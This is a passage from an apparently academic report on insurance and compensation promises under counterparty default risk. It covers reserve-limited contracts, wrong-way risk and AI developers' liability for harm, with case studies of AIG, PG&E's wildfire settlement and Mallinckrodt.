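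These surveys involved no real money and described default as a lottery based on the buyer's social security number. *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance and implications for an insurer's solvency* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2014) used real stakes. It asked 181 people in Germany to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800 with a 5 percent risk of theft. One participant, chosen at random afterwards, would own the real collection and receive its value in cash, unless it was stolen and no insurer paid. Participants stated the most they would pay for each of four policies, which differed only in their chance of default. Each policy had a sealed price, and anyone who offered at least that much paid the sealed price instead of their offer, so nobody could gain by understating what the cover was worth to them.

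| Chance of default | Fair premium | Median willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €40.00 | €54 |
| 1% | €39.60 | €49 |
| 2% | €39.20 | €40 |
| 3% | €38.80 | €29 |

The medians leave out 13 people who would pay nothing for any policy. A 1 percent risk of nonpayment lowers the median by about 9 percent, far less than the Stanford students' 29 percent, so the size of the reaction depends on the setting. The 9 percent fall is still much larger than expected-utility theory predicts, and a 3 percent risk lowers the median by almost half.

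Some people reject cover altogether if the insurer might not pay. In the household insurance experiments in *Is default risk acceptable when purchasing insurance?* (Zimmer, Schade and Gründl, 2009), some participants refused such cover even as a gift, though free cover could not have left them worse off. It made no consistent difference whether the insurer was insolvent or simply unwilling to pay. *Zur Bedeutung einer Ausfallbedrohtheit von Versicherungskontrakten* (Albrecht and Maurer, 2000) also found that more people refused a policy at any price as the insurer's default risk rose.

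If buyers react this strongly, a seller has a commercial reason to be safe. Zimmer and colleagues used their results to model an insurer selling to the same 181 people. After paying for the measures needed to keep its promise, the insurer was worth about €3,785 to shareholders with no default risk and €2,659 with a 1 percent risk. But a seller can profit from being safer only if its customers notice, and real customers rarely know the exact chance of default, as the participants did. In a preliminary study, people who read a rating agency's description of a BBB insurer put its chance of default at 8 percent on average, when the actual figure was about 0.3 percent a year.

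### The same chance of payment for every claim

Doherty and Schlesinger's model uses a single value of q for every claim. It treats default as exogenous, meaning that the seller fails because of an outside event, with a probability that does not depend on what it owes. Boonen and Jiang (2021) justify this assumption for a large market, where one contract does not affect whether the insurer stays solvent. The assumption works well for a homeowner insured by a national company, since one burnt house will not bankrupt the company.

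Arrow's contract survives in Cummins and Mahul's analysis because every claim has the same chance of failing. Default then reduces the value of each promised dollar by the same proportion, whether the loss is small or catastrophic, so the buyer has no reason to shift cover away from the largest losses.

A fixed q is a poor approximation for a developer with a reserve of $5 billion. The developer could easily pay a $1 million claim but could not pay a $20 billion one, yet the model gives both the same chance of payment. A buyer in the model also cannot make payment more likely by asking for a smaller indemnity. Biffis and Millossovich instead let default depend on whether the seller has enough money to pay what it owes, and Liang and colleagues later did the same with a random reserve.

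## Default when the promised payment exceeds a random reserve

In the model of Liang and colleagues, the seller defaults exactly when the contractual indemnity exceeds its reserve. Economists call this endogenous default. A buyer can therefore prevent some defaults by accepting a smaller promise. The paper's main result is that if the contract can refer to the reserve, a buyer does best with a promise that never exceeds it.

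### The reserve and the payment

The paper is about reinsurance, so the buyer is itself an insurer, but the mathematics applies to any risk-averse buyer. The buyer pays a premium π today, and the seller sets money aside, partly in cash and partly in risky investments. Later, both the loss X and the value of the seller's money, S, become known. The reserve for paying claims is

R = (S + π)⁺

where the plus sign means that a negative total counts as zero. S can be negative because the seller may suffer losses elsewhere that are larger than the sum it set aside. Uncertainty about S is the seller's background risk. It can come from financial markets, wars or pandemics, and it exists whether or not the buyer ever makes a claim.

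If the contractual indemnity I is no larger than the seller's random reserve R, the seller pays I. If I is larger than R, the seller defaults and the buyer receives τR, where the recovery rate τ is between 0 and 1. A large claim or a shrunken reserve can therefore cause a default. Liang and colleagues give the example of Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit Florida within two weeks of each other and caused insured losses of $30 billion to $50 billion. Several small reinsurers based in the state came under severe financial stress.

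Suppose the loss is 100, the reserve including the premium is 60, and τ is 0.5. If the seller promises to pay 100, it defaults and the buyer receives 30. If it promises 60, the buyer receives 60. If it promises 61, the buyer again receives only 30, because the seller defaults and half of the reserve is lost. If τ were 1, the buyer would receive 60 from a promise of 100, so the extra 40 would neither help nor harm the buyer.

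The buyer may still have to pay for that extra 40. Liang and colleagues set the premium at (1 + η) times the average contractual indemnity, where η is the loading, so the price depends on what the seller promises rather than what it will actually pay. They do this to avoid a circular calculation, since the actual payment depends on the reserve, the reserve includes the premium, and the premium would depend on the actual payment. In their model, the same loading applies to every contract, including those the seller can always honour.

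### Why cover should stop at the reserve

If S is never positive, the buyer should buy no insurance, because the reserve is then only what remains of the buyer's own premium, and the most the buyer can get back is a refund. This result depends on there being only one buyer. A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, can start with little more than their premiums and still be useful, because members who have no losses pay for those who do.

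Now suppose that S is never negative and that the price is fair, so the loading is zero. Mossin's advice in this case was to buy full cover. Liang and colleagues prove that the buyer should take full cover only up to the reserve:

I(X, S) = min(X, S + π)

The right premium solves π = E[min(X, S + π)], where E means the average. Suppose a buyer with wealth of 150 and logarithmic utility has a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100. The seller has set aside 50, and τ is again 0.5. A promise of 100 costs 10, which brings the reserve to 60. The best promise is smaller, so it brings in less premium and leaves a slightly smaller reserve. Solving π = 0.1 × (50 + π) gives a premium of 5.56 and a promise of 55.56.

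| Promise | Premium | Payment received after a loss | Wealth after no loss | Wealth after a loss | Equivalent guaranteed wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 150 | 50 | 134.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 140 | 70 | 130.6 |
| 55.56 | 5.56 | 55.56 | 144.4 | 100 | 139.2 |

The buyer would be better off uninsured than with the promise of 100, but a promise of just over half that size is worth almost 5 more than no insurance.

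With a positive loading, the best contract also has a deductible d:

I(X, S) = min(max(X − d, 0), S + π)

The buyer bears losses up to d, and the seller pays everything above that until the reserve runs out. This is Arrow's contract with a limit equal to the reserve.

The proof starts with contracts that all cost the same. If a contract sometimes promises more than the reserve, cutting the promise back to the reserve raises the payment from τR to R and frees some premium to buy cover for other losses. Once no promise exceeds the reserve, Arrow's argument applies, and the buyer gains by moving payments from smaller losses to larger ones until the largest losses use up the whole reserve.

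The remaining choice is how much premium to pay. If w is the buyer's initial wealth and u′ is marginal utility, the best contract satisfies

u′(w − d − π) = (1 + η) × E[u′(w − min(X, d) − π)]

The left side is the value of a dollar to a buyer who has just borne the whole deductible, and the right side is the cost of a dollar of cover, including the loading. Arrow's contract satisfies the same equation, although in his model the seller always pays. The reserve does not appear in the equation because, once it runs out, the buyer's wealth is w − X + S, so the buyer has got the premium back as part of the payment. A weak reserve therefore mainly lowers the limit and has little effect on the deductible.

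The buyer does best without any cover when the loading η is at least u′(w − M)/E[u′(w − X)] − 1, where M is the largest possible loss. The fraction is the value of an extra dollar to an uninsured buyer after the worst loss, divided by its average value to that buyer. In a numerical example, Liang and colleagues give the buyer wealth of 15 and a square-root utility function. The loss is 0 with probability 10 percent, 10 with probability 10 percent, and otherwise in between, with smaller losses more likely. The seller's reserve before the premium is 5. The critical loading is 0.4669, so the buyer takes no cover if the price is 46.69 percent or more above the average promised payment.

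The size of the reserve does not affect this critical loading. A buyer who would purchase from a strong seller would also purchase from a weak one at the same loading, but would buy less. At a 20 percent loading, a reserve of 8 is large enough that default risk does not change the best contract. By the formulas above, the buyer pays a premium of about 0.54, bears the first 6.7 of any loss, and receives 3.3 after the worst loss. With a reserve of 2, the deductible is still about 6.7, but the premium falls to about 0.42 and the payment after the worst loss falls to 2.4.

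Risk aversion also has its usual effect here, unlike in the models with a fixed chance of default. A more risk-averse buyer always chooses a lower deductible and pays a higher premium, because the seller never defaults under the best contract.

But a contract that never defaults can still pay very little. If the seller's investments collapse and S falls from 50 to 1, the limit falls with it, and a seller that pays 1 plus the premium has kept its promise in full. The buyer avoids the costs of bankruptcy but still bears the risk that the reserve will shrink. The theorem allows S and X to be related in any way, so it covers cases where the harm itself shrinks the reserve.

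### Promises that depend only on the loss

In almost all real compensation promises, the promised payment depends on the loss and not on the seller's finances. A fire policy doesn't promise less after a bad year on the stock market, and a developer's copyright indemnity doesn't depend on the developer's bank balance. The seller of such a promise can default, and sometimes the buyer should accept that risk.

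Suppose again that the loss is 100 and τ is 0.5, but the reserve now has an 80 percent chance of being 60 and a 20 percent chance of being 20. For simplicity, the table leaves out differences in the premium.

| Promise | Payment if the reserve is 60 | Payment if the reserve is 20 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Whatever is in the reserve | 60 | 20 | 52 |

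The seller always keeps a promise of 20. It breaks a promise of 60 one time in five, but that promise still pays two and a half times as much on average. A promise of 100 is never better than a promise of 60. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that a promise that depends only on the loss may exceed the smallest possible reserve but should never exceed the largest.

The proof of this result needs stronger assumptions than the proof for the contract that refers to the reserve. S must be independent of the loss and have a finite number of possible values. The payment must never fall as the loss grows, and never rise faster than the loss, since otherwise the buyer might gain by hiding a loss or making it worse.

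The best contract then has one layer of cover for each possible value of the reserve. If these values are s₁ < s₂ < … < s_N, the indemnity is

I(X) = Σᵢ [(X − lᵢ − (π + sᵢ₋₁)⁺)⁺ − (X − lᵢ − (π + sᵢ)⁺)⁺]

where the term with s₀ is zero. Each layer begins where the one below it reaches its limit, possibly after a gap in which the payment stays the same. The numbers l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N set the gaps. Liang and colleagues have no general formula for them, and calculate them numerically for a case with two possible reserves.

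The buyer and the possible losses are the same as in the earlier example. The loading is 10 percent, τ is 1, and S is 2 with probability 10 percent and 8 with probability 90 percent. If the contract can refer to the reserve, the best premium is 1.00 and the deductible is 4.53. If it cannot, the best premium is 0.74. The seller then covers the part of a loss between 4.60 and 7.34, pays nothing more until the loss reaches 9.18, and covers everything above that. The formulas give these payments:

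| Loss | Refers to the reserve, S = 8 | Refers to the reserve, S = 2 | Loss only, S = 8 | Loss only, S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 10 | 5.47 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 2.74 (default) |

For a loss of 10, the buyer without access to the reserve figure settles for a promise of 3.56, although nine times out of ten the seller could have paid 5.47. The gap between 7.34 and 9.18 exists because the seller can pay for the upper layer only when S is 8. A dollar of cover in that layer is worth only nine tenths of a reliable dollar, so the buyer wants it only after becoming poorer. The buyer's wealth stays at 9.66 in the lower layer and must fall to 7.82 before the upper layer begins. Doherty and Schlesinger's argument for buying less than full cover follows the same logic, but here it applies only to the largest losses.

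Bankruptcy costs would make the upper layer more dangerous. With τ = 0.5 and S = 2, this contract would pay 2.74 on a loss of 9.18 but only 1.37 on a slightly larger loss.

### Earlier models of endogenous default

The strict rule against promising more than the reserve depends partly on how Liang and colleagues set the price. Biffis and Millossovich had already modeled default as depending on the premium, the promise and the seller's random assets. In their 2012 version, the premium is lower when the seller might default, because it reflects what the seller expects to pay out. They found that full cover can then be best if default destroys no money and the buyer's other wealth is unrelated to the loss.

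In the example of the buyer with 150, a promise of 100 costs 5.56 under this pricing rule, the same as the promise of 55.56. If τ is 1, the two promises also pay the same amount, so the larger one does no harm. If τ is 0.5, the larger promise pays the buyer 27.8, which makes it about as good as having no insurance. The argument for a limit therefore depends on two possible harms from promising too much. Bankruptcy may destroy part of the reserve, or the buyer may pay for cover that the seller cannot provide.

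When default does destroy money, Biffis and Millossovich found that the best contract always leaves some losses uninsured. It usually has a deductible, even without a loading, because a buyer who bears small losses pays a lower premium and so has more left if the seller fails. In their numerical examples, the payment also levels off for very large losses. But they did not find a formula for the best contract, and they considered only contracts whose promised payment does not depend on the seller's assets.

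Other models take the reserve from regulation. *Optimal reinsurance in the presence of counterparty default risk* (Asimit, Badescu and Cheung, 2013) considers a seller whose capital must cover its promises with a given probability, such as the 99.5 percent that European insurance rules require. The buyer minimises a measure of risk instead of maximising expected utility, and may be more pessimistic than the seller about how much a failed seller would pay. The risk of default usually leaves the best contract unchanged, unless buyer and seller disagree strongly about that amount. Default is milder in this model because a failed seller still pays out all of its required capital and a fraction of what it owes beyond that.

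*Optimal Reinsurance with Regulatory Initial Capital and Default Risk* (Cai, Lemieux and Liu, 2014) returns to expected utility and adds the premium to the seller's regulatory capital. A larger promise now requires the seller to hold more capital. For a moderate premium budget, the best contract has a layer of ordinary cover and, after a gap, a second layer for extreme losses. The second layer equals the premium, because the premium is the money the seller has beyond its required capital. Liang and colleagues later showed that if the buyer can also choose the premium, the seller never defaults on the best contract under this kind of rule.

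In all of these models, the seller's investments are outside its control or fixed by a rule. In *Optimal Investment and Premium Policies Under Risk Shifting and Solvency Regulation*, Filipović, Kremslehner and Muermann (2015) let the seller choose how much risk to take. Under limited liability, shareholders keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while policyholders bear part of the loss if it fails. Buyers who foresee this may pay less for cover, as they noted in their 2011 version, so the seller can also lose by being unable to commit to safe investments. They found that capital requirements can leave the two sides better off by ruling out some of the riskier choices.

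In *Equilibrium recoveries in insurance markets with limited liability*, Boonen (2019) extended this work to many policyholders who face similar risks, and asked how they should divide what a failed seller has left. Suppose the reserve is 60 and two policyholders have lost 100 and 20. Bankruptcy law would normally divide the money in proportion to their losses, giving them 50 and 10. Under perfect pooling, each would bear a loss of 30. The policyholder who lost 100 would receive 70, and the one who lost 20 would receive nothing and pay 10 into a protection fund.

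If nobody can make policyholders pay such a levy, Boonen's solution is the constrained equal loss rule, which makes uncovered losses as equal as possible without requiring anyone to pay in. The larger claimant would get all 60 and bear a loss of 40, while the smaller one would get nothing and bear a loss of 20. Before the loss, when neither policyholder knows who will be worse off, both would prefer that the money go where it is needed most.

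### One buyer and many claimants

Liang and colleagues assume that a single buyer can claim the whole reserve. An AI developer, however, may owe money to thousands of customers and strangers after one accident, and a customer who accepts a limit on their own payment cannot make the others do the same.

Suppose a developer has a reserve of $5 billion and 20 customers who each lose $1 billion. If it has promised each customer up to $250 million, it can pay every claim in full. But if one customer negotiates a promise of $1 billion, the claims add up to $5.75 billion and the developer defaults. If τ is 0.8, the customers then share $4 billion in proportion to their claims. The customer with the larger promise receives about $696 million, and each of the others receives about $174 million. The default destroys $1 billion, but the customer who caused it is $446 million better off. Each customer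 therefore has a reason to demand a large promise, even though they would do better as a group with small ones.

A limit on the developer's total payments for one event would deal with this better than a limit for each customer. A customer that was the only one to suffer a loss could collect the full $1 billion, and if all 20 suffered losses, they would share $5 billion without bankrupting the developer. Insurance policies often include such aggregate limits.

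Developers' standard terms limit what each customer can claim for ordinary losses to about a year's fees. Together, these claims can't exceed what the customers paid in a year, so the terms tie the total promise roughly to the size of the business. But the theory supports a limit as high as the reserve, which is far more than the $300,000 a retailer can recover from a company with billions in cash. The copyright indemnities are uncapped, so the total could exceed any reserve if many customers claimed at once.

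A limit can also reduce what victims collect when other creditors have a claim on the same money. In the payments network example, businesses with claims of $20 billion shared a $5 billion reserve with suppliers and bondholders owed $5 billion, and collected $4 billion. If their claims had been limited to $5 billion, the size of the reserve, they would have collected only $2.5 billion. Liang and colleagues treat τ as independent of the size of the promise, but in a real bankruptcy a larger claim gets a larger share. A limit helps the victims only if it prevents the bankruptcy or greatly reduces its costs.

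People without a contract never agreed to a limit, and their claims also reduce the reserve available to customers who did. Only a change in the law could apply a single limit to everyone.

### Unknown probabilities and an unseen reserve

The model also assumes that the buyer knows the probability of each loss and of each value of the reserve. A homeowner's insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from decades of claims, but no such record exists for accidents in which AI agents cause billions of dollars in damage.

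If a contract can refer to the reserve, nobody needs to know the reserve's probabilities to set the limit, because the limit is whatever the reserve turns out to be. The premium and the deductible do depend on those probabilities, as does the size of a promise based only on the loss. Small errors can matter. In the example with two layers, S is 8 with probability 90 percent. By the same formulas, a buyer who thought this probability was below about 85 percent would drop the upper layer.

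AI customers also lack a reliable figure for S when the payment is due, and the contract that refers to the reserve needs one. Liang and colleagues say that regulators would have to require the seller to disclose S, for example in audited accounts or quarterly reports. Publicly traded American companies already publish quarterly accounts, but most private companies don't have to. Even a recent report could be badly out of date after an accident that drove away the developer's customers and investors.

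The developer would also have some control over the figure. If its duty to pay falls whenever its reserve falls, it can spend the money on computer chips or pay it to shareholders and still keep its promise. This worsens the incentive that Filipović and colleagues describe, because the developer would not have to default. Boonen (2016), an earlier version of the paper on dividing a failed insurer's assets, also considers the case where policyholders cannot monitor the insurer. AI customers have almost no way to monitor a developer, and people without a contract have even less.

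A fixed promise is easier to enforce because a claimant doesn't need to inspect the developer's accounts to see whether it has paid. But choosing the right amount still requires estimating in advance how small the reserve could be on the day of the claim.

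## Reserves that shrink when the harm occurs

An AI developer's reserve is likely to be smallest just after its systems have done great harm, because the event that creates the claims also damages the business that has to pay them. Banks call this wrong-way risk. They meet it mainly in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else and which can leave one party owing the other a large sum. *Wrong way risk*, an entry on the trade site Risk.net, quotes the industry's trade association, which defines the risk as occurring when the sum at stake is "adversely correlated with the credit quality" of the party that owes it.

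The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, describes two kinds of wrong-way risk in its guidelines *Counterparty credit risk* (2026). The risk is specific when it arises from the nature of the deal and general when defaults become more likely as markets do badly. A developer's promise to pay for harm done by its own models carries specific wrong-way risk. If investors lost faith in every AI company at once, and one of them then could not pay an unrelated copyright claim, the cause would be general wrong-way risk.

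### One loss and two possible reserves

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a loss of 100, and a seller has promised to pay all of it. The seller's reserve is usually 100, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is only 20. If the seller cannot pay in full, it hands over the whole reserve.

If the reserve is independent of the loss, it has a 10 percent chance of being low after a loss, and the buyer can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If that chance is 60 percent, the buyer can expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. If the reserve is always low after a loss, the buyer gets 20.

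| Chance of the low reserve after a loss | Chance of the low reserve without a loss | Overall chance of the low reserve | Expected payment after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 92 |
| 60% | 4.4% | 10% | 52 |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 20 |

The seller in the last row has a full reserve in every year without a loss, so a long record of healthy accounts is weak evidence that a seller can keep a promise that comes due only after a disaster.

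Dividing the expected payment by the expected loss gives a single measure of how much a promise is worth. The expected loss here is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the expected payment is 9.2, 5.2 or 2, so the promise pays 92, 52 or 20 percent of expected loss. When losses come in several sizes and the promise has no cap, the measure is

Σ pᵢ min(Xᵢ, Rᵢ) / Σ pᵢXᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the loss Xᵢ and Rᵢ is the reserve after that loss. For a promise with a deductible or a limit, the measure also counts the losses these leave unpaid, so it can be low even if the seller never defaults. It ignores risk aversion, so it is too kind to promises that fail in the worst cases.

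Wrong-way risk also changes how much cover is worth buying. In the two-layer example based on the model of Liang and colleagues, where the reserve did not depend on the loss, the upper layer was worth buying only if the seller had at least about an 85 percent chance of holding the larger reserve. Under wrong-way risk, the relevant figure is the chance that the seller holds that reserve after a big loss. If that chance were 40 percent, as in the second row of the table, the buyer would do better without the upper layer.

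Biffis and Millossovich let the seller's reserve depend on the size of the loss. In one case they study, the chance that the seller's assets exceed any given amount falls or stays the same as the loss grows. They also point out that a default may come when the buyer is already poor for other reasons. For example, if a retailer runs its shop on a developer's model and the developer withdraws the model after an accident, the retailer loses sales at the same time as its claim goes unpaid.

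### What a credit rating leaves out

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a company is to miss payments on its debts across all the circumstances it might face, most of which involve no disaster. A victim, however, needs to know how likely the company is to pay when harm has occurred and led to a claim. The three sellers in the table have the same overall chance of a low reserve, so a rating agency that looked only at that chance would give them the same rating.

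Banks make a similar mistake when they estimate how much a trading partner might owe, estimate separately how likely it is to fail, and multiply the two. The Basel Committee warns that the usual measures of exposure often ignore wrong-way risk, the risk that a partner will owe more just as it becomes less able to pay, and are almost useless for hedge funds that have handed over plenty of collateral. Its example is Archegos, an investment firm that had bet heavily on a few technology stocks. When those stocks fell together, Archegos owed its banks a very large sum and could not pay because the fall had also wiped out its wealth.

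### How harm reduces a developer's reserve

Customers who pay by the month or by use can leave a developer within weeks, but the developer's costs fall more slowly if it has long-term contracts to rent computing power. Suppose a developer has monthly revenue of $3 billion and equal costs, and an accident halves its revenue while its costs stay the same. It then loses $1.5 billion a month. If the courts take a year to decide the claims, the developer will have lost $18 billion before any victim is paid.

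A regulator may also order the model taken offline, or the developer may withdraw it while engineers look for the fault. Either step cuts off income even from customers who suffered no harm. A manufacturer with a fire in one factory can keep selling goods from its others, but a developer may run most of its products on a single model.

A company short of cash can sell new shares, but the price depends on what investors think of its future. To raise $10 billion, a developer worth $200 billion has to give new investors about 5 percent of the company, while one whose value has fallen to $20 billion has to give them a third. If the share price falls, employees who take much of their pay in shares may also want more cash to stay.

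Investors may refuse to put in money at any price. If a developer has $8 billion and owes victims $20 billion, the first $12 billion of new money goes to the victims and leaves the company with no cash. An investor would provide it only if the company would still be worth at least $12 billion after that. Specialist lenders do finance companies in bankruptcy, but they usually insist on being repaid before most other creditors, which leaves less for those creditors.

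Existing lenders can leave less money for victims. Loan agreements commonly let them demand early repayment after a missed payment, a large court judgment or a cut in the borrower's credit rating. The Basel Committee tells banks to watch for collateral that loses value when the borrower is most likely to default, and AI chips could be an example. If an accident reduced demand for computing everywhere, the chips might sell for less than the loan they secured. The lenders would then claim the unpaid balance from the developer alongside the victims.

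Because copies of one model share its flaws, the claims can also arrive all at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance of a $50 million claim in a year, for an expected cost of $500 million. If the claims are unrelated, the developer will rarely owe more than $1 billion, but if they all depend on the same fault, it has a 1 percent chance of owing $50 billion.

An accident at one developer could reduce the reserves of the others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 US nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation. A rival developer's guarantee would then lose value at the same time as the promise it backed.

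### Harm that raises the reserve

Some kinds of harm could leave a developer with more money. After a large cyberattack by AI agents, companies and governments might rush to buy defensive AI tools. The developer whose model carried out the attack could gain sales if its tools were the best available, though frightened customers might prefer a competitor's. A developer is most likely to benefit when the fault lies elsewhere, for example with criminals who used another developer's model. But then it may owe nothing, so its extra income does not help the victims.

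Biffis and Millossovich also allow for the possibility that a seller is better off after a large loss, because it holds investments that pay out in a disaster or has arranged in advance to borrow afterwards. A developer could make similar arrangements, as long as the same accident would not ruin the other party.

The state might also rescue the developer. Trout lists the prospect of a bailout as one of the things that distort AI companies' incentives, because it limits what they can lose. A rescue helps victims only if the money reaches them, and a government might care more about keeping an important model running than about paying old claims. The Basel Committee advises banks never to treat expected support as equivalent to a written guarantee. They should ask how likely the supporter is to step in, and whether it is willing and able to.

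### An illustrative developer

In this example, a developer has promised to pay for all the harm its systems cause in one year. The promise is unsecured, meaning the developer has set nothing aside for it and nobody else has guaranteed it. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real company.

There is a 95 percent chance of no harm, a 4 percent chance of $1 billion of harm, a 0.9 percent chance of $20 billion and a 0.1 percent chance of $200 billion. The expected loss is therefore $40 million + $180 million + $200 million = $420 million.

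The developer's reserve is normally $40 billion, and the smallest harm leaves it unchanged. It falls to $8 billion after the middle harm and $2 billion after the largest. A fall of this size does not require anything exotic if much of the reserve is money that investors were expected to provide:

| $ billion | Normal year, or after $1 billion of harm | After $20 billion of harm | After $200 billion of harm |
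|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| New money from investors | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost revenue and emergency costs | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Repayments to lenders with prior rights | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Reserve | 40 | 8 | 2 |

The next table assumes that victims receive the whole reserve when the developer defaults, with no share for suppliers or bondholders.

| Harm | Probability | Expected loss | Payment | Expected payment | Expected payment if the reserve stayed at $40 billion |
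|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | $40 million | $1 billion | $40 million | $40 million |
| $20 billion | 0.9% | $180 million | $8 billion | $72 million | $180 million |
| $200 billion | 0.1% | $200 million | $2 billion | $2 million | $40 million |
| Total | 5% | $420 million | | $114 million | $260 million |

The promise pays 114/420, or 27 percent, of expected loss. If the reserve stayed at $40 billion when the harm occurred, it would pay 62 percent. About three quarters of the difference comes from the $20 billion harm, which the normal reserve would cover in full. The $200 billion harm contributes less because the normal reserve would cover only a fifth of it.

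Almost all of the difference is due to timing. If the reserve fell to $8 billion or $2 billion just as often, but at random, its average would still be about $39.7 billion and the promise would still pay about 62 percent of expected loss.

Harm occurs in 5 percent of years, and this developer fails to pay in full in 1 percent of years, so it defaults after one harmful event in five. Those defaults follow the largest harms and leave 73 percent of the expected loss unpaid. A credit report that gave only the 1 percent annual rate might look reassuring despite these losses.

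The result depends heavily on the probability of the largest harm, which nobody can estimate well. The promise would pay 51 percent of expected loss without that harm, and 19 percent if it were twice as likely. Other effects could raise the payout. If demand for AI defence kept the reserve at $20 billion after the middle harm, the promise would pay 53 percent. If the state had an even chance of covering the whole shortfall after either of the larger harms, victims could expect 64 percent, slightly more than the estimate that wrongly assumes a constant reserve, but most of that improvement would depend on a political decision that nobody has yet made.

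### AIG's credit protection

The American insurer AIG had assets of $1.06 trillion at the end of 2007, but nine months later it could not meet its obligations. One of its subsidiaries had sold credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond or similar security fails to pay. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) attributes most of the trouble to swaps on $78 billion of securities that bundled other debts, many of them mortgages.

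AIG had also bet on property through its life insurance companies, which lent out their bonds, usually for a month at a time, and took cash as security. AIG invested 65 percent of this cash in assets sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. When the property market fell, AIG owed more on its swaps, while the investments it might have sold to cover that debt lost value.

The swap contracts required AIG to hand over collateral as the insured securities lost value, before any final default. The congressional auditor GAO notes that a decline in AIG's own condition also triggered collateral demands. Goldman Sachs, for example, had agreed to ignore the first 4 percent of any fall in value, but only while AIG kept a credit rating in the AA range. Terms like these protected the buyers and required the most collateral from AIG when it was weakest.

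By Friday, September 12, 2008, buyers of the mortgage-related swaps had demanded $23.4 billion in total, and AIG had handed over $18.9 billion. The following Monday, all three main rating agencies cut AIG below AA−, the fourth-highest grade, and total demands rose to $32 billion. That day, firms that had borrowed AIG's bonds also returned them and took back $5.2 billion in cash. On Tuesday, September 16, total demands reached $33.9 billion. AIG was $11.4 billion short, and the Federal Reserve lent it money. The agencies had made smaller cuts in May and June, but anyone who relied on the rating saw it fall below AA− only one day before the Federal Reserve's loan.

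Government help eventually reached as much as $182.3 billion. According to AIG (2009), $22.4 billion of this had gone to collateral for swaps by the end of 2008, and $12.1 billion to states, cities and other public bodies that had placed funds with AIG in return for a guaranteed rate. The New York Federal Reserve also financed a new company, Maiden Lane III, which bought the insured securities from the banks so that they would cancel the swaps. The banks kept the collateral they already held, which together with the purchase price gave them roughly the securities' face value.

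AIG's customers were therefore paid because of the rescue, so the case is poor evidence of what they would have received without one. The swap buyers were relatively well protected, since they already held about two thirds of the collateral they had demanded. Policyholders at AIG's life insurance companies had no such protection. McDonald and Paulson calculate that without the rescue money, eight of the eleven largest of these companies would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital.

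At least one bank, Goldman Sachs, saw the risk and bought protection from other firms against an AIG default. It held $8.4 billion of collateral from AIG against $13.9 billion of swaps, but believed that the insured securities had lost $9.6 billion. The protection covered slightly more than the $1.2 billion gap. A large bank can hedge against a developer's default in the same way, if anyone sells the protection, but a shopkeeper who does not know which company's agents might take down the payments network has no practical way to do so.

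### PG&E's payment in its own shares

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing enormous claims over wildfires that its equipment had started. It settled with the victims of fires in 2015, 2017 and 2018 for a nominal $13.5 billion, which it paid into a new fund, the Fire Victim Trust. Half was cash, part of which PG&E paid late. The trust's *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage* records a last instalment of about $592 million. The other half was about 477 million of PG&E's own shares.

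The shares were worth the promised $6.75 billion only at a price of about $14. In These Times' *After Getting Burned By Wall Street, California Fire Victims Fight To Reclaim* reports that the settlement assumed the price would rise to that level from about $9. At $9, the shares were worth about $4.3 billion, which reduced the value of the whole settlement to about $11 billion, or 82 percent of its nominal value.

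Shares in the company that did the harm are wrong-way collateral. Another fire started by PG&E's power lines would have created new victims and lowered the value of the shares held for the existing ones. The share price also stayed low for a long time. In 2021, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires PGE again vows to do better*, PG&E's shares were down 17 percent for the year, while the American stock market was up 14 percent. By the end of June 2021, the trust had paid out only $436.4 million. When it sold its first 40 million shares in early 2022, it received about $12 a share, about $80 million less in total than the settlement had assumed.

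Some claimants avoided this risk. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that PG&E settled with insurers and with governments in California entirely in cash, which they could use at once. People who had lost their homes had to wait for PG&E's share price to recover.

The price recovered, and the trust sold its last shares in December 2023. Its assets came to just over $14 billion, slightly more than the nominal settlement of $13.5 billion, although some of that was from lawsuits against other companies. The victims were still not paid in full, because the trust found that they were owed far more than the settlement. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) had awarded them $19.57 billion by October 31, 2026 and paid $13.96 billion. Each victim received 71.25 percent of their award in total, and the trust sent the last instalment on October 14, 2026.

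The permanent shortfall therefore came from the fixed size of the settlement, while the shares mainly caused uncertainty and delay. The 71.25 percent figure does not adjust for that delay, so a dollar that a victim of the 2015 fire received in 2026 counts as much as one received immediately.

### Mallinckrodt's reduced opioid payments

The drugmaker Mallinckrodt promised to pay opioid victims out of future earnings that did not materialise. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020, in part because of about 3,000 lawsuits over its marketing of addictive painkillers. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $1.7 billion in instalments to a trust. The trust's beneficiaries included individuals as well as state and local governments, which had borne much of the cost of the opioid crisis.

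Mallinckrodt was in trouble again within about a year of leaving bankruptcy. Its drug Acthar, which treats multiple sclerosis and infantile spasms, brought in $516 million in 2022, but sales fell by 20 percent in the first half of 2023. By the time the company announced a new deal with its creditors in August, its shares had lost about 92 percent of their value that year, according to Claims Journal's *Mallinckrodt Second Bankruptcy Would Cut $1 Billion From Opioid Settlement* (2023).

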